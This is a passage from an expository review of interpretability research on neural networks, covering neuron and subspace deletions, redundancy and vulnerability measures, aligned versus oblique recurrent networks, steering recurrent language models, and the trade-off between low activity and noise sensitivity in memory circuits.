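Morcos and colleagues' rough explanation is that memorizing takes more of a network's capacity than learning the structure of the data, so a random deletion in a network that memorizes is more likely to hit a neuron in use. If so, the more fragile network uses more of its neurons. Its information may be spread across many neurons, but each neuron holds something the others lack.

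The relationship also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks to classify the same small photographs, varying only the initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalized best tolerated more deletions than the five that generalized worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, deletion tolerance and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914. The researchers also drew random subsets of 48 settings and chose the setting with the highest deletion tolerance from each. That setting was among the five best in test accuracy 83% of the time. Deletion tolerance therefore predicts generalization well in these networks, but the correlation does not show that increasing a network's tolerance would improve its generalization.

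### Two neurons for grammatical number

Elman's small network had to store whether a subject was singular or plural, and he found this information along a principal component. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for it in single neurons of a much larger recurrent network. Their LSTM, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, had two layers of 650 neurons each. They set each neuron to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance.

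Two neurons stood out because deleting either one did substantial damage, neuron 988 only when the subject was singular and neuron 776 only when it was plural.

| Test sentences | Neuron deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 988 | 100% | less than 10% lower |
| "the boy openly and deliberately greets" | 988 | 98.7% | 82% |
| "the boy near the car greets" | 988 | 99.2% | less than 10% lower |
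| "the boy near the cars greets" | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| "the boys near the cars greet" | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| Natural sentences of many kinds | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

Only deleting these neurons consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the hardest sentences, where a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. In the easiest sentences, such as "the boy greets", accuracy stayed high whichever single neuron was deleted.

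Lakretz and colleagues attribute the difference to a second, more distributed code. They trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all the neurons except these two at the subject itself, then applied it to later words. It worked for several words, but around the second noun of "the boy near the cars" it was wrong almost every time, because the other neurons now encoded the number of the latest noun. This short-range code still gives the right answer when both nouns have the same number or there is only one noun. It did not fully compensate for the loss of neuron 776 when both nouns were plural, and accuracy fell to 78.3%.

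The long-range memory resembles the single loop from the previous section with gates added. Neuron 988's input gate opens at a singular subject to let new information in, then mostly closes before the next noun. Meanwhile, its forget gate preserves the stored content. No other neuron does this over the same distance, so deleting neuron 988 destroys the long-range memory.

Finding both number neurons, 776 and 988, required test sentences built to separate subject and verb. The natural sentences revealed only neuron 776, because deleting neuron 988 had no comparable effect on average accuracy. An experimenter who tested only short sentences would have concluded that the network has no important number neurons.

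### Informative neurons that a network can lose

Two years earlier, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, had reported a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model trained on reviews. The model's activity also proved very useful to classifiers, and on two collections of film and product reviews it improved on the best previous results by a significant margin. It would be natural to suppose that the classifiers needed this "sentiment neuron". Donnelly and Roegiest later found that classification largely survives its removal, which means that other neurons also carry sentiment. (How far the language model itself depends on the neuron when it predicts text is a different question, because the model may use other information than a classifier does.)

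Morcos and colleagues looked for a general relationship between information and importance, again in feedforward networks. For each neuron they took the average activity for its preferred class, μ_max, and the average over all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A neuron's selectivity is 1 if it is active for only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from deletion was only 0.095. In networks that classified photographs it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was none. Mutual information, which also detects neurons that carry a little information about many classes, predicted the damage no better.

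A neuron is informative if someone can infer the relevant value from its activity, and necessary if the network fails without it. An informative neuron may be unnecessary because other neurons carry the same information or because later layers ignore it. So even when a neuron's activity clearly follows sentiment or grammatical number, researchers still have to delete the neuron to find out whether the network needs it. Neurons 776 and 988 are informative, but they are necessary only for sentences in which the short-range code fails.

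### Influence that activity does not reveal

Conversely, neurons with unremarkable activity can have a large influence. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to control an agent on a simulated track. The agent earns a reward by stopping in a short zone near the middle. On half of the training trials nothing marks the zone, so the network has to work out the agent's position by adding up its speed over time.

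Their main example is a network of 512 ReLU neurons. Its code for position is distributed over neurons but concentrated in a few directions. The first two principal components are enough to decode the agent's position, and most neurons contribute to several components. One might expect such a code to tolerate the loss of a few neurons.

To measure a neuron's influence, Hawes and Nolan set its recurrent output to zero for a whole trial while leaving its connection to the output layers intact. This separates the neuron's effect on the network's memory from any direct effect on the decision to stop. They fed the network a constant speed and recorded how far the deletion moved the place where stopping was most likely, a distance they call the neuron's displacement score.

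Hawes and Nolan could predictably shift where the agent stopped by zeroing or rescaling small groups of high-scoring neurons, each less than 2% of the neurons (ten at most). In one test they zeroed only the four highest-scoring neurons. They needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their contribution to the principal components instead.

The displacement score predicts the effect of other deletions, as expected, since it is itself derived from deletions. The failure of the alternative rankings is more informative. Neurons with similar activity, or similar contributions to the leading components, could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour. Hawes and Nolan tested this on the 16 neurons whose activity correlated best with location, comparing the effect of deleting the eight with higher displacement scores with that of deleting the other eight. Such differences can arise because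 two neurons with the same activation may have very different output sensitivities.

Even a neuron that is silent most of the time can be indispensable. The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. One of these networks has 150 ReLU neurons and receives random noise at every step. It imitates a process with two hidden states by crossing between two clusters.

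Six "kick neurons" start these crossings, three for each direction. While the activity stays in a cluster, their total input is far below zero, so ReLU keeps them silent. Two larger populations, about 70 neurons altogether, accumulate the noise and gradually bring one group of kick neurons close to its threshold. A little more noise then activates that group, and its neurons excite one another and push the activity towards the other cluster.

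The researchers ran the network for 60 steps with and without interventions, keeping the starting points and noise the same. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the activity in its current cluster, as did cutting off the noise that reached them through the larger populations. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. Switching continued in control runs where the researchers intervened on neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations, so not every intervention stops it.

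Average activity would be a poor measure of how much these six neurons matter, because they act during brief crossings. A one-time deletion in the middle of a cluster would change nothing, since a silent ReLU neuron already has an activation of zero, but a sustained deletion also removes the neuron during the crossings, when the network depends on it.

### Redundancy and vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose separate measures of how many neurons carry a piece of information and how many it depends on. Let X_1, …, X_n be the activations of n neurons, X all of them together, and Y the variable of interest, such as the correct label. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The conditional version I(X_i; Y | X_−i) is the number of bits that neuron i adds when all the other neurons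 are already known. The measures are

redundancy = [I(X_1; Y) + … + I(X_n; Y)] / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = [I(X_1; Y | X_−1) + … + I(X_n; Y | X_−n)] / I(X; Y).

Redundancy is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of the information alone. Vulnerability is the average number of neurons whose individual loss would make that piece inaccessible. Both range from 0 to n, the number of neurons. With three neurons, the possibilities include the following.

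| How three neurons hold one value | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds a copy | 3 | 0 |
| One holds it, the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |
| Only all three together reveal it (their parity) | 0 | 3 |
| Any two together reveal it, but no single one does | 0 | 0 |

The parity code is distributed over all three neurons and is also the most fragile, since losing any one of them destroys all the information about the value. In the last code, no neuron is informative by itself or necessary, so recording or deleting neurons one at a time would not show where the value is.

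Both measures are averages, so they can hide a mixture of encodings. Gutknecht and colleagues give the example of four neurons in which one pair holds a bit as its parity and each neuron in the other pair holds a copy of a second bit. Redundancy and vulnerability both equal 1, as they would if each bit were held in its own neuron.

Deleting neuron i increases the remaining uncertainty about Y by exactly I(X_i; Y | X_−i) bits, whether the experimenter replaces its activation with zero, the mean or a value drawn from an unrelated input. No later computation can recover those bits from the surviving neurons, so Gutknecht and colleagues can derive a minimum error rate that rises with the neuron's vulnerability.

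The actual damage can be much greater than this minimum because a trained network's later weights don't change when neurons are deleted. In the spread code from the earlier example, without noise, the stored value can be recovered from any one of the 100 neurons, so redundancy is 100 and vulnerability is 0. Yet the network fails once 50 neurons are gone, because its readout threshold is fixed. Lowering the threshold would restore perfect accuracy. The difference between setting neurons to zero and setting them to their mean in Morcos and colleagues' networks must have a similar cause. Either constant destroys the same information, so only the response of the later weights can differ.

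Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether vulnerability predicts damage, using feedforward networks that recognise handwritten digits. They examined three hidden layers of five neurons each in ten training runs and rounded every activation to one of eight levels so they could calculate the information exactly. For each neuron, they divided I(X_i; Y | X_−i) by the total information, then set the neuron to zero and measured the fall in test accuracy. The rank correlation between this ratio and the fall in accuracy was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers, and 0.72 over all 150 neurons. They also tried five common measures of importance, based on the size of a neuron's weights, its activity or the gradient of the error. None of these correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers.

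Dropout, which trains a network while randomly chosen neurons are switched off, changed vulnerability far more than redundancy. Gutknecht and colleagues switched off one of the five neurons in a layer, picking a new one at random for each example. The layer's vulnerability fell by roughly two orders of magnitude, while redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the earliest of the three layers. Deleting a neuron from a layer trained with dropout then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the layers trained without it. Dropout hardly changed the accuracy of the undamaged network. It can evidently protect information without putting many more copies of it into single neurons, for instance by making it recoverable from several combinations of neurons.

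The protection may cover only losses as large as those the network was trained to withstand. Vulnerability measures the damage from deleting one neuron, so a value with two copies has a vulnerability of 0 even though two deletions can erase it. Morcos and colleagues tested larger losses in feedforward digit classifiers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of their neurons switched off. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the deleted fraction reached the dropout fraction. Past that point, networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network makes only as many copies as it needs to survive dropout.

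In a recurrent network, the damage from deleting a neuron can grow over time, which these feedforward tests could not show. In the group of 100 linear neurons that all take the group's average, each neuron holds the stored value, so the vulnerability is 0. But if one neuron stays deleted, the output fades. At first the weaker activity still carries the information and only the readout's scale is wrong, but if the neurons are noisy, the signal eventually falls below the noise and the information is lost too.

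## Perturbing the output direction and the main activity directions

Deleting a neuron perturbs the hidden state along one axis, but if a network spreads its information over many neurons, perturbing any one of these axes may do little damage. One can also shift the hidden state along the readout direction, which changes the output immediately, or along the first principal component, the direction in which the activity varies most. In some trained networks, which Schuessler and colleagues call aligned, the readout direction overlaps with the largest principal components, so the two shifts have similar effects. In networks they call oblique, the readout direction is almost perpendicular to the largest components, and the network recovers from a shift along the readout direction but not from one along the components.

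### How readout size determines the regime

The output z is the dot product of the readout weights w_out with the state x, so

z = ρ ‖w_out‖ ‖x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. (In these networks x is each neuron's activity before tanh, and the readout acts on it directly.)

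The task fixes z, so the two lengths determine ρ. Suppose a network of 256 neurons has to produce an output of 1, and each neuron's activity has a size of about 1, so x has a length of about 16. If the readout weights have length 1/16, ρ must be 1, and all the activity at that moment has to lie along the readout direction. If they have length 1, ρ must be 1/16, and the component along the readout direction accounts for only 1/256 of the squared length of x. Two unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/16, so a network with large readout weights needs hardly more alignment than would occur by chance.

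Schuessler and colleagues compared these two settings. At the start of training in a network of N neurons, the small readout weights had a length of about 1/√N and the large ones had a length of about 1.

Schuessler and colleagues argue that a recurrent network with large readout weights cannot stably shrink its activity and keep it aligned with those weights. When they added noise during training, the activity had a similar magnitude whatever the size of the readout weights. Without noise, training with large readout weights could produce networks that were neither aligned nor oblique, but these were unstable. With noise, networks first reached a fragile solution of this kind, which further training slowly turned into a stable, oblique one. Feedforward networks with large output weights can keep their early solution, known as "lazy" because training hardly changes their internal representations.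 The oblique regime is therefore specific to recurrent networks.

Schuessler and colleagues trained networks of 512 neurons on five neuroscience tasks to test whether readout size controls the regime more generally. Training could change all the weights. The small readout weights grew but stayed far smaller than the large ones. In every task, small initial readout weights led to aligned networks and large ones to oblique networks. The contrast was weaker when the recurrent weights started small enough that activity initially died away. Standard software starts with large readout weights, so a researcher who keeps the default and trains with noise should expect an oblique network.

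### Which components carry the output

In one of the five tasks, a network traces a circle with its two outputs, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a brief input pulse. Schuessler and colleagues trained an aligned and an oblique network, each with 256 neurons, on this task, changing only the recurrent weights. They then tried to reconstruct the outputs from the largest principal components and measured R², the share of the outputs' variation that the reconstruction reproduces. With two components, R² was 0.99 for the aligned network and 0.005 for the oblique one. The oblique network needed eight components for an R² above 0.9.

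Both networks concentrate their activity in a similarly small number of directions. Four components accounted for 90% of the variance in the aligned network, and five did so in the oblique one. However, only the aligned network carries its output on the directions with the most activity.

The largest components of the oblique network's activity can also be misleading. In the aligned network, activity along the first two components rotates one way for clockwise trials and the other way for anticlockwise trials, as the outputs do. In the oblique network, it rotates the same way for both. The opposing rotations that produce the output appear only in components with little variance, so a plot of the first two components would not show them.

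Because the output constrains so little of an oblique network's activity, training from different starting weights can produce different solutions. Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks differed from one another more than aligned ones, although how much more depended strongly on the task.

Recordings from monkey motor cortex suggest that alignment varies along a range rather than falling into two groups. The cosine between the activity and a fitted readout of hand velocity was 0.04 to 0.07 during a cycling task. It was 0.13 for hand or finger velocity in two other movement tasks. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface, where the experimenters had typically chosen a readout within the main components.

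### Shifts along the readout and the main components

Schuessler and colleagues compared the two regimes by shifting the network's activity at a single moment and then letting it run undisturbed. In the circle-tracing task, a shift along the readout weights pushed the oblique network's output to about 80, although the correct output stays between −1 and 1. The same shift changed the aligned network's output much less, but the error was still visible after the oblique network had returned to its original course. A shift of the same length along the first principal component left both networks permanently ahead or behind in their cycle.

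They then varied the size and timing of the shifts in all five tasks, choosing directions at random from those spanned by the readout weights or by the two largest components. For each set of directions, they plotted the later error against the size of the shift and measured the area under the curve. The area for readout shifts was about the same as the area for shifts along the largest components in aligned networks, but much smaller in oblique networks.

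These measurements leave out the first five units of time after each shift, which is half a turn in the circle-tracing task. If the task had required the correct output at the moment of the shift, the oblique network would have seemed more fragile than the other, because the output's sensitivity at that moment equals the readout weights, which are much longer in the oblique network. The sensitivity of its output several time units later lies much more along the main components. "Robust to a shift along the readout" therefore describes the network's later behaviour, not its output at the moment of the shift.

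### Why the oblique network recovers

A network that keeps producing a signal without further input needs positive feedback along a few directions. Schuessler and colleagues argue that these directions make up much of the largest principal components. The feedback sustains a shift in activity along them. In an aligned network, the readout direction is one of them, so a shift along the readout persists. In an oblique network, the readout direction lies almost entirely outside the feedback loop, so a shift along it dies away, while the main activity continues and can bring the output back to its correct course.

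Oblique networks also develop negative feedback along the readout direction. Their readout weights are large, so even slight random activity in that direction would disturb the output, and training with noise favours networks that suppress this activity. The negative feedback hardly affects the positive loop, which is mostly perpendicular to the readout direction.

A simple linear example shows how much difference feedback makes. Suppose that activity along a direction decays at rate 1 without feedback and at rate 1 − g with feedback of strength g. Let g be 0.9 for a main component, 0 for a direction without feedback and −3 for a direction with negative feedback.

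| Feedback along the direction | Shift of 1 after one time unit | Variance from constant noise, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (g = 0.9) | 0.90 | 10 |
| None (g = 0) | 0.37 | 1 |
| Negative (g = −3) | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A network can thus recover from a readout shift without negative feedback, as long as positive feedback does not sustain the shift. Negative feedback should make recovery faster, but we cannot tell from the shift experiments how much it contributes. The clearest evidence for negative feedback comes from Schuessler and colleagues' comparison of random fluctuations along the readout with those along randomly chosen directions. In aligned networks, the fluctuations along the readout were larger, because positive feedback amplifies noise as well as signal. In oblique networks, they were smaller in all five tasks, which the absence of positive feedback alone would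 not explain.

### Groups of neurons and learned subspaces

An experimenter can find the readout direction and the principal components without knowing what each part of the activity does. In a network that performs several tasks, the experimenter may want to disable one task and spare the others. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared two ways of doing this in recurrent networks of 256 neurons. One removes a group of neurons, and the other removes a learned subspace, which is a set of directions found by training.

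To find the subspaces for tasks A and B, they multiply the hidden state by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks. They train Q together with two linear readouts so that the first block contains enough information to perform task A and the second enough to perform task B. The third block, the residual, holds everything else. They then run the original network on new trials. At every step they set one block to zero, convert the result back into a hidden state with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.

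The form of Q determines what setting a block to zero removes. If Q can only reorder the neurons, each block is a group of neurons. If Q can rotate the space, each block is a set of perpendicular directions, and setting it to zero projects out those directions. A general invertible Q also allows the subspaces to meet at other angles, which can spare one task when the two patterns overlap. Suppose the state is m(1, 0) + c(1, 1), where m is information about motion and c is information about colour. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, c), which removes motion but also damages the colour pattern. An angled removal instead subtracts m(1, 0), where m is calculated as the first activation minus the second, and leaves c(1, 1) intact.

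Saha and colleagues scored each division by how selectively it damaged the tasks. The score was the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with negative results set to zero. A score near 1 would mean that each removal ruins its intended task and barely affects the other.

Their first networks learned 11 tasks at once, with over 95% accuracy on each. The main comparison used two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. A neuron counted as specialized if the variance of its activity was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons were specialized in the softplus networks, compared with only 30% in the tanh networks.

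| What was removed | Score, softplus | Score, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by their variance in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even when Saha and colleagues trained the grouping of neurons in the tanh networks, the grouping scored only 0.08. The two tasks therefore use overlapping neurons but partly separate directions. An experimenter who deleted groups of neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

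Subspaces do not separate every pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues also paired the task of comparing two stimuli with a version that adds a delay, and with one in which the network must ignore stimuli in a second channel. The best scores for these pairs were about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks. The tasks in each pair share most of their computation, so it may be impossible to damage one without the other, whichever directions are chosen.

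### Predictive axes and necessary subspaces

Saha and colleagues ran a stricter test on ten tanh networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Each judgement has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%. Subspaces free to lie at any angle to each other separated motion from colour, but groups of neurons and perpendicular subspaces did not, even with 50 dimensions for each.

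| Removed at every step | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduces accuracy on motion judgements almost to chance but lowers accuracy on colour judgements by less than four percentage points. Removing the residual impairs both judgements about equally, so the network also relies on activity that the two judgements share.

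A flexible matrix might create such a separation by distorting the space, so Saha and colleagues also tried random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and matrices trained on shuffled targets. The random matrices scored 0.0009 on average and those trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the matrices trained on the true targets. The separation must therefore depend on how the network organises its activity.

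They also tried a simpler method, using regression to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion and colour axes predicted the strength of their stimuli with an R² of 0.77 and 0.76, and were almost perpendicular to each other. The context axis had an R² above 0.999. Yet projecting out any one of these axes at every step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

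Regression can find an excellent predictor that the network does not use. Suppose neuron 1 has activation s + n and neuron 2 has activation n, where s is the signal and n is an unrelated fluctuation. Their difference is exactly s, so regression gives the direction (1, −1)/√2. If the network's readout adds the two activations, its output is s + 2n. Projecting out the regression direction changes both activations to s/2 + n, but their sum is still s + 2n. In the removal formula, the activity along this direction is large, but the output's sensitivity to it is zero.

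Saha and colleagues conclude that the computation needs many directions. Their finding that the damage became more selective as the subspaces grew, up to 15 to 20 dimensions each, directly supports this. But their comparison with regression varies more than the number of directions. They trained the subspaces to reproduce the correct decision, whereas the regression axes predict the strength of the stimulus, and only the subspaces allow angled removal. The failure of the regression axes therefore does not rule out serious damage from perturbing a single direction.

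### Transplanting a memory into a maze policy

Another way to test a subspace is to keep it and scramble everything else. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* applies this test to a gated recurrent network that navigates mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network receives only the nine squares around its position as input. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze with its hidden state intact. It can therefore remember the route it found, and it eventually repeats an efficient path.

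The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to find the part of the hidden state that tracks the route. This method finds pairs of directions, one in the hidden states and one in a numerical description of the routes, whose components correlate as strongly as possible. In the trained network, the correlations stayed above 0.7 for at least ten pairs. A random network constrained to produce the same actions had strong correlations for only about three pairs.

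The researchers then took the hidden state of a network that had already solved a maze and inserted it at the start of an episode, sometimes after randomizing part of it. They recorded how long the agent took to settle on an efficient route.

| Hidden state at the start | Most common search time |
|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 steps |
| Complete state from the solved maze | about 50 steps |
| Most correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomized | about 50 steps |
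| Most correlated dimensions randomized, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

Randomizing the dimensions that correlate with the route eliminates the whole benefit of the transplanted memory, while randomizing the others has no noticeable effect. This is stronger evidence than the correlations alone because it tests whether the route-related dimensions are both necessary and sufficient for the benefit. The published procedure leaves the number of preserved dimensions as a variable, K, so the result does not show how concentrated the memory is.

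The paper infers that the remaining dimensions are causally irrelevant to navigation, but recurrence could also explain the result. The experimenters randomized these dimensions only once, and the same kind of policy usually returns to its cycle after a random one-time shift. The preserved dimensions might therefore restore the randomized ones within a few steps, even if navigation depends on those dimensions later. Randomizing the remaining dimensions at every step would distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent still found its route in about 50 steps, these dimensions would be unnecessary throughout the episode, not just at its start.

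### Steering larger recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) steered versions with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters by adding one direction to the activations that pass between layers. The direction was the difference between the average activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that did not. Steering worked, but often less strongly than in transformers of similar size. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in a transformer, and it had little or no effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent state itself. Shifting RWKV's state once, just before its reply, made it tell a story in French. Steering both the activations and the state had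 less effect than the two separate effects combined, perhaps because a change in the activations already reaches the state.

One direction can therefore alter some behaviours, but this doesn't show that these models concentrate their general abilities in one subspace. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations at a bottleneck layer by a constant, usually 2 or 5. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models from the broader Mamba family and six benchmarks. They describe the bottleneck as a small number of dominant subspaces, but in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates. Amplifying 87% of the candidates may show that the layer limits performance, but it is poor evidence that a few directions are responsible.

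## Memory held in one direction or passed along a chain

A network that must remember a single number can hold it along one direction for the whole delay, or pass it through a series of directions that ends at the readout. The loop and the doubling chain in the earlier worked examples are small versions of these two solutions. Qian and Pehlevan asked which solution is best when a network must limit its connection weights, its activity or its sensitivity to noise. The loop is better for keeping weights small, while the chain is better for keeping activity low. But a chain with low activity is very sensitive to noise, and a shift can do the most damage in the directions where the network is least active.

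### The recall task and the loop

The network is linear and runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t), y = c · x

Here x is the hidden state, b holds the input weights and c is the readout direction. The term −x makes each neuron's activity fade to 37% of its initial value after one unit of time if nothing replenishes it. A brief input pulse delivers a number z, and the output must equal z after a delay τ but can take any value at other times. Since the network is linear, it solves the task for every z if a pulse of 1 produces an output of 1 at time τ.

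Many networks meet this condition, so Qian and Pehlevan compared them by two quantities. The first, E_x, measures activity as the squared length of the hidden state, summed over all time after a pulse of 1. The second, E_W, is the sum of the squares of all recurrent and input weights. They looked for the networks that minimize E_x + λE_W, where increasing λ favors smaller weights over lower activity. They fixed the length of c at 1 because a network could otherwise reduce its activity without penalty by shrinking its input weights and enlarging its readout weights.

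When weights are heavily penalized, the best network is a loop with the rank-1 matrix W = αccᵀ. This matrix multiplies the component of the hidden state along c by α and feeds only the result back along c. The stored value then fades at rate 1 − α. For delays of one unit or more, the best α approaches 1, so the value barely fades. The recurrent and input weights then each add about 1 to the total weight penalty. Qian and Pehlevan prove that no network whose activity eventually dies away can do the task with a total penalty below 2.

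Ordinary training also tends towards this loop. If all the weights start small, gradient descent pulls b and c towards each other and adds a multiple of cbᵀ to W. The input, the readout and the feedback soon share one direction. For delays longer than two units, training pushes α above 1, which would make the activity grow without limit. If the experimenter caps α at 1, training ends at the minimum-weight solution.

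The loop requires a lot of activity because it holds the value at nearly full size for the whole delay. Letting the value fade somewhat helps a little, since activity then stops sooner after the readout. The best choice is α = 1 − 1/(2τ), which gives a total activity of about 2.7τ. Adding neurons doesn't lower this total, because the loop uses only one direction.

### The chain

The hidden state must have a length of at least 1 at readout to produce an output of 1, but it can be much shorter before then. Qian and Pehlevan show that the activity cost of a network with N neurons cannot fall below τ/N, and that a chain comes within a constant factor of this limit.

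In the chain, N perpendicular directions form a sequence that ends at c. Activity along each direction fades at rate a and drives the next direction at rate k. With a = N/τ, the signal reaches the end of the chain at about the right time and fades quickly afterwards. If k is much larger than a, the signal can start tiny and grow as it travels. The activity cost then approaches πτ/N if the input weights are chosen to minimize it. For 50 neurons and a delay of 10 units, this is about 0.6, compared with 27 for the best loop. However, the recurrent weight cost is more than 2,000 for such a chain and about 1 for the loop.

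The chain length that best balances the two terms is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so reducing the weight penalty λ by a factor of 16 doubles the length. These exponents apply only to this simple kind of chain. But Qian and Pehlevan also numerically optimized networks of 30 or 50 neurons without prescribing their form, and the rank of the recurrent weights again rose as λ fell. The resulting networks resembled amplifying chains with some feedback connections.

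Activity can also be reduced without a chain. Qian and Pehlevan built a network from oscillations at many frequencies that all peak together at time τ and largely cancel during the delay. In the first version, the oscillations cancelled only in the output while the neurons remained fully active, and the lowest activity cost was again about 2.7τ, regardless of the number of neurons, N. Shrinking all activity perpendicular to the readout direction reduced this cost to about 2.3τ/N.

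### Why low activity makes noise worse

That last step shows how a network can reduce its activity by becoming more sensitive to noise. Any linear network that does the task can reduce its activity perpendicular to c by a factor of 100 and keep the same output, if the connections from those directions into c become 100 times stronger and the connections from c back to them become 100 times weaker. The signal's squared activity in those directions then falls by a factor of 10,000. But noise does not shrink with the signal, so a shift of 0.1 in one of the perpendicular directions passes through the strengthened connections and moves the output 100 times as far as before. The loop has no perpendicular activity, so it cannot reduce its activity this way.

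To measure the resulting sensitivity, let q(s) be the output sensitivity when a time s remains until the readout. If independent noise of variance σ² enters every neuron throughout the delay, each disturbance reaches the output multiplied by the sensitivity at that moment. The variances add up, so the noise in the output has variance

σ² ∫₀^τ |q(s)|² ds.

Qian and Pehlevan extend the integral to infinity and call the result E_q. E_q doesn't depend on when the readout happens, and σ²E_q is an upper bound on the noise in the output.

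The product of E_x and E_q cannot be arbitrarily small. As we saw earlier, the output sensitivity multiplied by the hidden state equals the final output throughout the delay:

q(τ − t) · x(t) = 1 for every t between 0 and τ.

Adding this up over the delay gives τ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how large such a sum can be. The square of the integral of q · x is at most the integral of |x|² times the integral of |q|². Therefore

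τ² = (∫₀^τ q(τ − t) · x(t) dt)² ≤ ∫₀^τ |x(t)|² dt × ∫₀^τ |q(s)|² ds ≤ E_x E_q.

The final step holds because E_x and E_q also include times outside the delay, which can only add to them. A loop with α = 1 has |x| = |q| = 1 throughout the delay, so both integrals equal τ and the first inequality is an equality. If a network reduces its E_x to 0.1τ, its E_q must be at least 10τ.

The simple chain is far more sensitive to noise than this limit requires. With k = 2a, Qian and Pehlevan's formula gives an E_q of about 3,300τ for ten links and more than a billion τ for twenty. When they added a penalty γE_q to the objective and made the penalty on weights very small, the optimized networks came close to the limit, with E_x ≈ √γ τ and E_q ≈ τ/√γ. For γ = 0.01, this gives an activity term E_x of 0.1τ and an E_q of 10τ. During most of the delay, the activity has a length of about 0.3 and the sensitivity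 has a length of about 3. So a network can use far less activity than a loop without becoming as fragile as a strongly amplifying chain.

The bound applies to shifts and noise of a fixed absolute size. It does not cover removing a direction, which can destroy the memory in either solution. It also does not depend on how the code is spread over neurons, because rotating a linear network together with its input and readout leaves E_x, E_q and E_W unchanged. A chain with one neuron per link therefore has the same values of these three quantities as a chain in which every link involves all the neurons, although deleting one neuron does far more damage to the first chain.

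This conflict between penalties is specific to recurrent networks. Qian and Pehlevan note that in feedforward linear networks, penalties on activity and on weights largely favour the same solutions, and that both arise naturally from training for robustness to noise.

### Influential directions with little variance

An amplifying chain uses many directions, but its activity looks low-dimensional. Suppose each link multiplies the signal by g. Counting back from the readout, the variance falls by a factor of g² per link, and the participation ratio can never exceed

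(g² + 1) / (g² − 1),

however long the chain is. For a doubling chain the limit is 5/3. In a doubling chain of ten links, the last two links account for 94% of the variance, so a plot of the first two principal components would show almost all the activity. The first link accounts for about three millionths of it. Yet when the signal enters, a shift to the first link has 512 times the effect on the output of an equal shift to the last link at the moment of readout.

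Qian and Pehlevan found the same pattern in their optimized networks. As activity was penalized more heavily, the rank of the recurrent weights rose, but the participation ratio of the activity stayed small. They also calculated how strongly the output would respond to a small shift in each direction at each moment of the delay. In the networks that reduced activity the most, the directions with the most variance were not the ones that most affected the output.

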